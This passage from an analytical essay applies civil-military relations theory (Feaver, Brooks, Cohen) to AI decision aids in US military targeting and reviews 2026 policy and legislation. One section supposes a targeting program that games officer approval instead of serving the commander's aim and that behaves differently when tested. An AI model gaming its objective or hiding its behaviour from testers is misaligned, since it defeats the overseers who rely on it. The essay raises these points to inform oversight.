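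General law does little to close this gap. CNN reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where the military may use AI in the process. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon already uses. These could lead to rules for decision aids, but neither is itself a rule about how an officer should treat a recommendation.

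### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), applies to AI across the defense and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and its associated guidance, which listed prohibited uses and set minimum safeguards for uses with serious consequences. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the change a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

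The memorandum's definition of the chain of command supports treating AI as advisory. It describes the chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective. Software is not an individual, so on this wording it cannot be a link in the chain.

The memorandum does not specify how closely those individuals must examine a machine's output. Its only mention of human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. It requires AI systems to be "controllable," meaning that someone can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. A weapon that attacked without approval could meet this definition if a person was watching and able to intervene. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable at every level, but the duties it attaches to that accountability concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance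 and civil liberties, not targeting.

Other parts of the memorandum could improve human review. Within 120 days, the secretary and the director of national intelligence were to create a curriculum that teaches staff what current AI can and cannot do. Agencies also had to submit standard methods for testing AI. A separate clause stops suppliers from disabling or altering systems on which the military depends. Outsiders cannot enforce the policy, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can use in court.

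Secretary Hegseth's 90-day deadline to update Directive 3000.09 passed on September 3, 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, which would leave the 2023 version as the latest public text. The president's brief instructions require the update to respect the chain of command and "operational authorities" and to fit the memorandum's broader policy of faster adoption. Hegseth could keep, define or drop the phrase about appropriate human judgment and still claim to have followed the instructions.

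### What Congress proposed for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a more detailed set of rules on June 10, as part of its draft of the annual defense bill. Most of the language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, while requiring that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force."

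The committee's text requires that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and fall back on manual control. Controllers must also receive enough data to monitor it. These requirements suit a drone in flight better than a program that gives advice, because an operator can order a drone home, but an officer can still remember which target a program ranked first after switching it off.

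The requirement to keep records would do more to govern advice, because systems would have to preserve the data and logic behind target selection. After a strike on a school, a defense secretary or a congressional committee could then check whether software had proposed the target, which database entry it relied on and whether anyone had questioned the result. Without records, civilians would depend on the memories of the officers whose conduct they were examining.

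It is uncertain how much such records would explain. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute contrasts AI with conventional planning, in which many specialists check one another's work. Clark says that an AI system may take the same factors into account, but that it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its decision. A log could then show the system's inputs and outputs but little of its reasoning. Such a log would still be useful in a case like Minab, where the apparent fault was an outdated entry in the data.

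The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Aviation regulators use similar reports to find faults before they cause a crash. This method depends on somebody noticing the problem. If an officer approves a mistaken recommendation and nobody later checks what the bomb hit, the mistake will go unreported.

The committee's text would require the Pentagon's chief office for operational testing to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The text would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

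Perhaps the largest change would be to the rules' legal standing. The committee would write the directive's review process into law, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Kelly's provision also codifies the directive. Now, a defense secretary can rewrite the directive, and a president can order the secretary to do so, as Trump did in June. Codification would give AI's advisory status a legal basis closer to that of the chairman's advisory role, which is set by statute.

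The House Armed Services Committee addressed a different weakness, the directive's omission of planning software. Its version would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. It names operational planning, target development, weaponeering and recommendations to attack, which would cover most of the steps at which Maven advises a commander. Clark called it a "big change," because American planners had used such systems heavily in the war with Iran. However, the House text leaves the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon, so it does not determine how much human review the software needs.

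Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told the magazine that AI planning tools call for legislative oversight "at a minimum." He also worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improved. This is a fair objection to codification, because a statute is harder to correct when it's out of date, though it is also harder to weaken in a crisis.

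The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared it with the Senate committee's version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its research and testing title has sections on the autonomy of unmanned ships and on data security for AI systems, but none that sets a standard of human judgment. The act has nine divisions, so either committee's proposals could still appear elsewhere in it. The December text was still awaiting passage, and the committees' rules would bind the Pentagon only if they were in the version that became law.

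### The unpublished targeting doctrine

Military doctrine may already have moved beyond the rules Congress was debating. In the revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg described on June 25, 2026, the military foresees AI initiating action while people monitor it. The military approved the revision in April without announcing it and has not released it, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni about the Bloomberg report. The latest public edition is from 2018.

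SoftwareSeni describes a commander who supervises the AI's recommendations, watches for civilians and can veto a strike, sometimes with only seconds to do so, but no longer approves each attack in advance. This is a secondhand account of an unreleased document, and much depends on what the doctrine means by "initiate."

Software could start the targeting process without an order. A program might spot a launcher, send a drone for a closer look and request options from a weaponeer. It would still be advisory if an officer had to approve the strike, but it would have gained influence over how the staff spent their time.

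It could also mean that software starts an attack, which goes ahead unless someone stops it. A program with that power is no longer an adviser and would probably count as part of an autonomous weapon system, because the usual definition includes weapons that an operator merely supervises. A bill before the U.S. Congress explicitly includes them, and Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapon systems in much the same way. Unless an exemption or waiver applied, such a system would therefore need the senior review that decision aids do not need.

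The difference between approval and veto is greatest when there is more to check than people can manage. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, and an officer has time to examine 60 and rejects six. If strikes need approval, 54 go ahead and the 40 that nobody examined have to wait. If strikes go ahead unless vetoed, the same review by the officer results in 94 strikes, including those 40.

American commanders are expected to follow doctrine unless exceptional circumstances justify a departure, but it lacks the force of a presidential order and cannot override the rules of engagement. It also shapes how staffs train and what they regard as normal. By law, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whom Congress barred from command, is responsible for developing joint doctrine, including the guidance on how much commanders may leave to machines. The chairman can therefore influence how commanders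 use AI without giving an order.

### How allies word the human role

America's allies have chosen similarly flexible terms. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, finds that several Western militaries require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement. These standards emphasize human judgment without requiring strict human control over every task.

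Britain's 2022 policy on defense AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy allows this involvement to consist of limits set before use. Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defenses might have to fire faster than a person could react. "Involvement" is arguably a weaker word than "judgment," since a person can take part in a process without weighing anything. Britain has also said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, a commitment the American directive lacks.

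NATO's 2021 principles apply to AI applications in general, so they cover decision aids as well as weapons. This wider scope matters in practice because NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Allies agreed to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to keep clear human responsibility for it. They also agreed that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the principles do not specify who must exercise the judgment, or at which step.

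A declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 also covers decision-support software. Dozens of states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. It asks governments to train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The declaration addresses the problem with machine advice more directly than Directive 3000.09 does.

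The members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, had adopted guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. They agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because no one can transfer accountability to a machine, and that autonomous weapons should operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control." Like the American memorandum's definition, these principles keep software out of the chain of command, but they barely address software that advises everyone in the chain from outside it.

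An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a hypothetical targeting cycle of less than 90 seconds in which a commander acts on a recommendation written by AI. It concludes that published Australian doctrine has not yet set the standard that the law and the army should apply to that commander. Commanders in that position could know that they were responsible for the strike but not how much checking would be enough.

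### Two ways to read a looser rule

When an elected government relaxes a rule on human review, it can look like civilian control at work, since the president and the secretary of defense set the policy and officers carry it out. Hegseth has said that the department's AI "will work for us" and that he would judge models on whether they were accurate, relevant and free of ideological constraints on lawful military use, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. A general who preferred slower, fuller checks would be offering expert advice, which civilians may reject because their right to be wrong extends to rules about software.

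Some evidence suggests that the administration sees its policy this way. The president signed the June memorandum openly, and Vice President JD Vance, speaking at the Air Force Academy, urged service members not to let AI make their decisions for them. Wanting the military to adopt AI quickly is compatible with expecting officers to make the decisions.

The same relaxation can also deprive civilians of the means to use their authority. This is an inference from Brooks's distinction between civilian authority and civilian control. Suppose the president forbids strikes near a port, but nobody enters the restriction in the targeting software. Under an approval rule, an officer who knows about the order has a chance to catch the mistake. Under a veto rule, the strike goes ahead if that officer is looking at another target, and the president's order has no effect even though no one disobeyed it.

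The two cases differ in how much civilians can still learn and undo. A government that loosens the rule on approvals but keeps good records, tests its systems and publishes its doctrine can discover that it was wrong and tighten the rule again. If it can no longer see the results, it may be unable to reassess its choice. By this measure, the American changes of 2026 are mixed. The yearly review of the directive helps civilians correct mistakes. The secrecy of the targeting doctrine makes correcting them harder for voters and for any member of Congress who has not seen the doctrine, and the proposed cut to the testing office would make it harder for the secretary too.

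A new president could restore the old approval rule on the first day in office but might not have enough experienced staff to apply it. If analysts and lawyers had spent four years monitoring software instead of examining targets, they might have lost practice or moved to other jobs.

Elected civilians in the American system include both the president and Congress, so a change that the executive makes alone may bypass Congress's authority. Vincent reports that creating a combatant command like the new Autonomous Warfare Command requires legislation, yet the officials setting it up wrote that if Congress did not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." AI's advisory status in targeting still depends largely on the restraint of whoever runs the Pentagon, whereas the rule excluding the chairman of the Joint Chiefs from command has lasted since 1949 because it does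 not.

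## Feaver on monitoring and punishment

Rules that limit AI to an advisory role have little effect unless someone detects and punishes violations. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver built a theory of civilian control around those two tasks. Huntington and Janowitz had relied mainly on officers' professional character to secure obedience. Feaver agreed that character matters, but he also asked what officers gain by acting against civilians' wishes, how likely civilians are to find out, and whether civilians will then punish them.

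Feaver adapted his theory from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Harnly (2024), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gives the example of a homeowner who hires an electrician. The homeowner can't judge the wiring, so the electrician can recommend needless repairs or do careless work, which economists call moral hazard. The homeowner also can't be sure beforehand that the electrician is as skilled as advertised, a problem known as adverse selection. In Feaver's version, civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. He wrote about everyday disputes over policy, budgets and operations in established democracies, not about preventing coups.

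### Working, shirking and getting caught

Feaver treats civil-military relations as a sequence of choices. Civilians decide how closely to monitor the military. The military then either works, meaning it diligently does what civilians want, or shirks, meaning it does something else. If civilians detect shirking, they decide whether to punish it. Each side anticipates the later steps, so an officer who expects no punishment may shirk openly.

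A staff that works through the night to win a war the president wanted to limit is shirking in this sense, even though it isn't lazy. *Agency Theory*, an article that tests Feaver's model against African cases, sets out the criteria he used. Some concern whether the military is doing what civilians asked, with full effort and reasonable competence. Others concern its relationship with civilians, who should make the key decisions in substance as well as in name and decide which matters to leave to officers. The military should also avoid conduct that weakens civilian authority in the long run, even if it carries out its current orders.

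Officers have many chances to shirk when they advise civilians. They may exaggerate a threat or the cost of a mission they want to avoid, and civilians depend on their advice much as car owners depend on a mechanic who profits from expensive repairs. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, adds foot-dragging and leaks to the press. Feaver counts such conduct as shirking even when the officers are right about the policy. He thought "foolish working" served a republic better than "enlightened shirking," which follows from his view that civilians have a right to be wrong.

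Civilians have several ways to monitor officers. The table lists Feaver's roughly in order of how far they intrude on the military's work.

| Tool | How civilians use it |
|---|---|
| Limits on delegation | They set the strategy or the rules of engagement themselves |
| Contracts | They offer officers more autonomy in return for working |
| Screening | They choose whom to admit and promote |
| "Fire alarms" | They rely on journalists, think tanks or rival services to report trouble |
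| "Police patrols" | They send inspectors, order audits, require reports and hold hearings |
| Revocation | They take back authority they had delegated |

Civilians can also punish the military by cutting a budget, rebuking a general in private, forcing an officer to retire at a lower rank or, for a crime, using a court-martial. Closer monitoring is itself a punishment, because officers prize their autonomy. Economic models generally assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish the agent. Feaver dropped that assumption because officers have a moral standing that most employees lack. They have agreed to risk their lives for the country, and a politician who disciplines them may lose public support.

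### When obedience pays

One line captures a simplified version of the theory. An officer complies when

g < p × k

Here g is what the officer gains by shirking, p is the probability that civilians detect it, and k is what the officer loses if punished, in the same units as g.

Suppose the defense secretary has told a commander to avoid targets near a port, and the commander thinks the restriction is a mistake. Using invented figures, let g be 3, k be 10 and p be 0.5. The expected punishment is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which exceeds g, so the commander complies. If the staff then starts building its target lists with an opaque decision aid and p drops to 0.1, the expected punishment falls to 1. That is less than g, so the commander shirks.

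The commander is indifferent when p is 0.3. If civilians can't raise p above 0.1, they would have to make the punishment more than three times as severe, with k above 30, to get the same obedience.

This version assumes that civilians punish all the shirking they detect. If they punish only half of it, the expected punishment at p = 0.5 is 2.5, and the commander shirks even without the decision aid.

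In Feaver's full game, civilians are also players, and they monitor less closely when monitoring is more burdensome. How much officers gain from shirking depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians'. Officers care about policy, autonomy and honor, and a strong sense of honor can make them work when the other incentives favor shirking. The likelihood of punishment depends on each side's political strength.

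According to Owens, Feaver used these variables to compare the Cold War with the 1990s. During the Cold War, civilians and officers often wanted different things, but civilians could monitor closely fairly easily, and officers expected punishment. President Truman had helped create that expectation by firing MacArthur, a popular hero, even though Truman himself was unpopular. In the 1990s, civilians still monitored closely, but officers shirked more. The gap in preferences had widened, and officers didn't expect President Bill Clinton, who had an uneasy relationship with the military, to punish them. In the simplified condition, g had risen and punishment had become less likely, so a high p was not enough to prevent shirking.

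Colin Powell's resistance to Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly became a standard example of military shirking. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare it with MacArthur's insubordination to study when civilians punish shirking. Clinton, unlike Truman, had to compromise.

### Officers who can hide behind a machine

Risa Brooks applied the idea of shirking to AI in her 2018 War on the Rocks article. She predicted that AI would widen the gap in knowledge between civilians and officers, because people find it hard to explain why a machine produced a given result. Political appointees would need technical training to challenge arguments based on AI output. They might also suspect officers of "hiding behind the technology" to promote a strategy they already preferred.

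A commander who wanted to strike near the port could have the staff raise the program's weight on military value or leave out shipping data. Either change would move the port's targets up the list without anyone falsifying anything. The defense secretary would see a ranking from a program with a good test record. If a human planner had put the port first, the secretary could have asked why and judged the answer.

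A decision aid could also reduce the punishment. Suppose the secretary does find out about the strikes, but the commander blames the software. If the secretary accepts this as an honest mistake and the punishment falls from 10 to 4, the expected punishment at p = 0.5 is only 2, so the commander gains by shirking. To prevent this, civilians would have to hold commanders responsible for how their staffs set up the software as well as for the strikes they approve. This point and the port example are inferences from Feaver's model, not findings about real commanders.

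AI could also make honest advice less persuasive. Brooks recalls the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the expert Lee Sedol. One move in the second game was so hard to explain that Lee left the room to think about it, and AlphaGo went on to win that game. A general who brought the president an equally baffling recommendation might fail to persuade him even if it were right. Brooks expected that civilians might discount such advice or consult AI advisers of their own. Like rival services in Feaver's model, a separate civilian system could give the president a second opinion from a source with different interests.

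### Logs that someone has to read

The same software can make officers easier to monitor. A conversation between a general and a planner may leave no trace, but a program can record which options it displayed, who changed a setting and what the officer approved. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would require some records of this kind. Investigators could also rerun the program with the saved data and a different weight on civilian deaths. If the port then dropped to tenth place, they would know to ask about that weight.

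Even a complete log does not guarantee detection. Suppose the program records everything, and inspectors read 20 percent of the records and recognize half the shirking in them. Then p is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as with the opaque aid. Unless inspectors got better at recognizing shirking, they would have to read more than 60 percent of the records to raise p above 0.3. Civilians could detect more by concentrating on risky cases, such as strikes near a restricted area or changes to the program's weights just before an operation.

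Officers may adapt by seeking more influence over decisions the log does not cover. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, written before AI decision aids came into wide use, Coletta and Feaver (2006) studied how new monitoring technology affected limited uses of force. They compared cases from different technological eras and found support for the idea that officers who see their autonomy disappearing bargain tacitly over how many resources the president will commit to a crisis. A commander who knew that inspectors would review every target might therefore press for a larger force at the start. Better logs would then give civilians more control over individual strikes, but the main disagreement would move to the earlier decision about the size of the operation.

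### Software has nothing to lose

The agent discussed so far is an officer who uses AI. People also delegate tasks to the AI itself, and punishment doesn't work on it. Nobody can court-martial a targeting program, so k is zero. Developers may train a model with rewards and penalties, but these change the program and don't deter it from misbehaving later.

Principal-agent theory can still help with the other steps. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, applied it to AI in public administration, where governments may use software for tasks such as reviewing tax returns. They accept that AI has no intentions, but its output can diverge from what officials want because of biased training data, model errors or a badly defined objective. Officials then have to oversee an agent whose workings they can't fully observe.

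Wuttke and colleagues identify three difficulties with governments' use of AI. Officials may be unable to assess how a system reaches its results, they may become dependent on it as their own staff lose the ability to do the work, and people may have no clear way to contest its decisions. The researchers warn of "failure by success," in which early efficiency gains encourage governments to use AI more widely before these problems become apparent.

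The paper's survey experiment in Britain covered taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Descriptions that emphasized AI's efficiency raised people's trust in government but reduced their sense of control. When the descriptions highlighted one of the three difficulties, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether governments actually lose control, and Wuttke and colleagues rely on theory for that.

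Decisions are especially hard to contest in military targeting, though this is an inference, since the paper covers civilian services. People wrongly refused a benefit can complain to a legislator, and Swain (2014), in *About Face*, cites research by McCubbins and Schwartz showing that Congress relies on such complaints as a fire alarm. Someone killed by a mistaken strike can't complain, and the survivors usually have no representative in Congress, so military lawyers, analysts, journalists and investigators have to raise the alarm instead.

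People cannot punish software, so they control it by selecting, testing, monitoring and withdrawing it. Selection raises the adverse selection problem again, because a supplier has reason to overstate a program's accuracy. The military can reduce this risk by testing the program on images the supplier has never seen. It can also test under the conditions in which units will use the program, since one that reliably finds launchers in the desert may miss them in snow.

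Once a program is in use, analysts need to check a sample of the targets it ranked low or ignored, as well as those it recommended, to find what it missed. Withdrawing the program is a credible option only while people can still do the work without it.

### Errors, wrong aims and identical copies

According to Swain, Feaver defined shirking in 1998 to include incompetence and defiance, as well as carrying out orders in a way that undermines civilians' ability to make later decisions. With software, it helps to distinguish an error from a divergent aim.

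If a program labels a truck under a tarpaulin as a missile launcher, better images or more training examples may correct the error. A different problem arises if a developer trains a program to maximize the share of its recommendations that officers approve. The program may learn to favor targets that look convincing on a screen over those that matter most to the campaign. Every label could be correct, and the list would still not serve the commander's purpose. Greater accuracy would not help, because it would only make the program better at getting officers' approval.

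Testers can look for the difference by supplying the missing facts. If the program then stops recommending the truck, it had probably made an error. If it still favors easily approved targets, someone needs to change its objective. This test could fail with a system that can tell a test from a real operation, since it might behave differently in use.

Copies of a program also share their mistakes. Suppose three analysts each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a decoy for a launcher, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. Three copies of one image-recognition model with the same 10 percent error rate have the same internal settings, so they give the same answer when they process the same picture in the same way. Their majority vote is therefore wrong 10 percent of the time, as often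 as a single copy.

Different headquarters look at different pictures, so their copies of the model will not always fail at the same time. But if the training data contained few launchers under camouflage netting, every copy will be weak at spotting them, and an enemy who discovered this could exploit it along the whole front. Human officers also share some blind spots, because they attend the same schools and follow the same doctrine, but one of them may have seen launchers hidden this way before.

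Uniformity helps the people in charge. Testing one copy of a program lets them learn a good deal about all the copies, and once engineers find a fault, they can correct it everywhere. Civilians cannot correct a bad habit in a thousand officers as quickly. But civilians who want a second opinion on a program's advice need a different program or a person. If the president's civilian advisers and the generals get the same advice from the same model, that agreement is weak evidence that either side is right.

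### When Congress and the president disagree

Feaver's basic model has a single civilian principal. The political scientist Deborah Avant extended it to the American military, which has two, the president and Congress. Huntington had already argued that divided civilian authority gives officers latitude, and Avant explained that when the two disagree, the military can play one against the other.

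Harnly, an Air Force officer, tested the idea on three disputes and found that divided principals do not reliably give the military more freedom. Between 2013 and 2016, the Air Force and the Obama administration wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft, but Congress forbade it. From 2017 to 2019, the Air Force wanted to keep space operations for itself. Congress at first resisted creating a separate Space Force, but approved it after President Trump pushed for one.

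The Air Force fared better in the remaining case, in the early 1990s, when Congress adopted the service's preferred policy on repealing the ban on women flying in combat. Harnly concluded that much depends on which branch has authority over the issue and on the coalitions that form around it. She also found an instance in which the Air Force wanted less autonomy, contrary to Feaver's assumption that the military wants more. Because she chose the A-10 and Space Force cases for seeming to contradict the usual view, they show that Avant's pattern has exceptions but not how common they are.

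Disagreement between the branches can help civilians monitor military AI, because Congress may want information that the executive would rather withhold. An administration that has promised rapid adoption might not want to publicize a failed test or a list of mistaken strikes. Congress can call officers to a public hearing or require reports by law. It could ask how often officers reject the software's recommendations, who changed its settings and what later investigations found. It could also ask to see the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon has not released.

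If officers reject only 1 percent of a program's recommendations, the program may be very accurate, or the officers may not be checking them. A committee could tell which only if someone independent reviewed a sample of the approved targets.

Congress also controls the money. Swain recounts how the Federal Trade Commission became strongly pro-consumer during the 1970s, and how its budget was cut in 1979 after pro-business members joined its oversight subcommittee. Congress could similarly withhold part of a targeting program's funding until the Pentagon handed over its records. Brooks expected AI to make oversight harder for Congress as well as for civilians in the Pentagon, so committees would need technical staff to interpret those records.

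Officers can face conflicting demands from the executive and Congress. Suppose a defense secretary tells a general to promote a new targeting program, and a senator then asks in a hearing whether it works. If the general says it often fails, the senator would see that answer as working, but the secretary might see it as shirking. The general also has more to fear from the executive. World Politics Review's *U.S. Civil-Military Relations’ Neglected Component* notes that officers serve "at the pleasure of the president," who can fire them. Congress has slower means of punishment, such as cutting a budget or refusing to confirm a promotion.

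### Objections to the model

Critics have questioned whether obedience divides neatly into working and shirking. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On Obedience* (2020) finds an implied criticism of Feaver in Shanks Kaurin's book *On Obedience*, which treats obedience as a continuum of intention and action. An officer ordered to check every machine recommendation might check the important ones properly and skim the rest. Feaver's criteria leave some room for this, since they include how fully the military is doing its duty, but his game still allows only working or shirking.

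Others doubt that officers calculate as the model supposes. Maurer (2021), in *Paved with Good Intentions?*, argues that public actors are not necessarily rational and that their state of mind matters when they breach a norm. Feaver had answered this kind of objection in *Armed Servants* by counting honor among the things officers value, so the model can include it. In the worked example, a commander who would feel ashamed to disobey might gain only 0.5 from shirking, and so would comply even when the opaque aid cuts the expected punishment to 1.

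This reply makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because almost any behavior will fit if the analyst can adjust the officer's preferences afterward. In *Principled Agents* (2017), Jeff Donnithorne tried to be more specific by adding each service's culture to Feaver's framework. On this account, the Navy and the Army might respond differently to the same order from the same president. If so, the same rule about checking AI advice could work well in one service and badly in another.

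Monitoring might also weaken the motives that make people work without it, an effect economists call crowding out. *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment in which principals did not trust agents enough to leave them unmonitored, and most agents worked harder when monitored. This supports Feaver's basic assumption, though not all agents responded this way, and a laboratory task is very different from work in a military headquarters.

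The model's variables are also hard to measure. Owens writes in the same essay that civilians monitored the military intrusively in the 1990s and that there was practically no civilian oversight during the Clinton years. If a sympathetic reader of Feaver can describe the same period in both ways, analysts need a clearer standard for close monitoring. Counting inspections would not be enough, just as counting stored logs would not show that anyone had read them.

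Another objection concerns civilians who abuse their authority. Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* argues that research on civil-military relations has largely ignored this danger. Maurer, in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, calls it the inverse of the principal-agent problem, in which the agent has to decide what to do about a principal who may be violating the Constitution. Analysts can use Feaver's model to identify when an officer resisted the president, but not to determine whether the officer was right.

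Feaver limited the theory to militaries that accept civilians' right to punish them. *Agency Theory* disputes this limit, noting that even a weak civilian government may get help from abroad, as when the African Union revoked Mauritania's membership after a coup in 2005. The coup stood, however, so the example does not show that such penalties work.

In 2025, Feaver judged that he had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice" in an earlier article on Huntington and Janowitz. He had learned the importance of norms from three decades of American experience, and he urged scholars to work on those that build trust between civilians and officers. Brooks had reached a similar view about AI in 2018, when she expected personal trust to matter more as technology made it harder for civilians to check what officers told them.

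## Cohen on questioning expert advice

In Feaver's theory, civilians watch for officers who shirk. Eliot Cohen, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was more interested in loyal, hardworking officers who give mistaken advice. His book *Supreme Command* (2002) follows four leaders of democracies at war: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau of France, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion of Israel. All four questioned their generals relentlessly, and Cohen argued that this made the generals better.

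### The unequal dialogue

Cohen called this relationship the "unequal dialogue." Connelly (2010), in *The Unequal Professional Dialogue*, describes it as a conversation that has to be candid, and sometimes offensively blunt, but in which the political leader always has final authority. The leader may ask about anything, call for other options and overrule the answer. The officer has to give reasons. According to Claremont Review of Books' *Supreme Command*, the four leaders might coax or bully but did not dictate, and they promoted men who disagreed with them. In PBS NewsHour's *Conversation Supreme Command*, Cohen recalled that when the head of the Royal Air Force caught himself yelling at Churchill and apologized, Churchill replied that in war "you don't have to be nice, you just have to be right."

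Cohen wrote his doctorate under Huntington but came to disagree with him. In a television interview, C-SPAN's *Supreme Command* (2002), he said that war is political throughout, which makes it hard to separate technical matters from political ones. He also doubted that officers are as much like doctors and lawyers as Huntington supposed, because generals spend most of their careers preparing for war and seldom fight one. A general planning an invasion lacks the kind of evidence a surgeon has after a thousand operations. Targeting software has a similar weakness if Lindsay is right that wars supply too little data to learn from.

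Experts disagree on some technical questions. In 1943, British bomber commanders wanted to drop strips of aluminum foil, code-named Window, to jam German radar. The officers in charge of Britain's air defense objected because the Germans could copy the technique and Britain had no defense against it. Churchill had to choose between a risk to bomber crews and a risk to British cities. If either command had set up a decision aid, it might have shown a clear recommendation and no sign of the disagreement.

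### Churchill's questions about exercise Victor

In January 1941, General Alan Brooke, who commanded the forces defending Britain, ran an invasion exercise called Victor. It assumed that the Germans could land five divisions on the Norfolk coast against heavy opposition and have them all in action within 48 hours. Cohen (2016) describes what followed in *Military Commanders Part 2*.

On March 30, Churchill asked for the details. He wanted to know how many ships had carried the divisions and how many vehicles, guns and tons of stores they had brought. He also asked how many men had landed in the first 12 hours, what percentage the Germans had lost, what had happened to the transports during two days of fighting, and whether German fighters had controlled the air over the beaches. He then asked the same officers to plan a British landing of exactly the same size in France, assuming that Germany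 had naval superiority in the Channel.

Brooke replied on April 7 that the exercise assumed the Germans would lose 10 percent of their force in the crossing and 5 to 10 percent on landing, and that they would use petrol and food they found in Britain. Churchill kept pressing. He pointed out that on the last two days of the exercise the Germans were credited with 1,500 fighter sorties and the British with 432, although the Germans had farther to fly. He also asked why the Germans were assumed to have captured so much petrol, and never got an answer. The exchange ended in mid-May.

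Churchill asked because the chiefs of staff were debating whether to send tanks to the Middle East. General John Dill, the head of the army, was among the advisers who thought the danger of invasion too great to send them. Churchill disagreed, and the convoy went. It lost one ship to a mine and delivered about 250 tanks. Churchill's questions addressed the estimate on which the case for keeping the tanks at home depended, though the letters don't prove that the questions settled the matter. Brooke, who had stood up to him throughout, later became head of the army.

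### When questioning becomes meddling

Many officers would call Churchill's letters meddling. FPRI's *Dereliction of Duty Redux* (2007) summarizes the view of the political scientist Michael Desch, who thinks separate spheres for civilians and officers produce better relations and better policy. Desch blamed the troubles of the Iraq War on civilians' "willful disregard for military advice" and considered Cohen's model intrusive. Questioning also takes staff time. Brooke was answering letters about an exercise while preparing for a possible invasion.

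Cohen told PBS NewsHour that two stories often told by people who share Desch's view are inaccurate: that politicians interfered in Vietnam and lost, and that they stayed out of the 1991 Gulf War and won. Civilians closely controlled the air war over North Vietnam, but General William Westmoreland had a free hand in the south and kept his command for four years. In the Gulf, the military largely determined when the fighting stopped, and by 2002 the United States seemed about to go back to finish the job.

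Cohen also distinguishes questioning generals from dictating to them. He told C-SPAN that his book gives politicians no mandate to bark orders at generals. In Cohen's account, Churchill's military judgment was often no better than his subordinates', and it didn't need to be. His advisers usually revised their views when they had no plausible answer to his questions, and he revised his when they did.

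Reason's *Command Performances* (2003) raises the harder objection that if great leaders are rare, their example may be of little use to the ordinary politicians who usually govern. Cohen replied on PBS that Lincoln had served for only about a month in an Indian campaign and never heard a shot fired in anger, but was good at asking basic questions, such as what the army was trying to do and how it would do it. This is a fair answer to the concern that politicians lack military knowledge, but Cohen's evidence is limited because he chose four men he had always admired, all of whom won. To learn how much the questioning contributed, he would also have needed to study leaders who questioned their generals just as hard and lost.

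### How an adviser can decide without authority

An adviser who controls what a leader sees can settle a decision that the leader formally makes, for instance by choosing which options to present. Officers learn to choose the middle of three plans, as General Dempsey observed, and a leader may do the same. In a hypothetical case, if a staff offers 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 troops, 20,000 looks moderate. If it offers 20,000, 40,000 or 80,000, then 40,000 looks moderate, though nobody has lied. The order of the options also matters, because people tend to judge later options against the first one they discuss.

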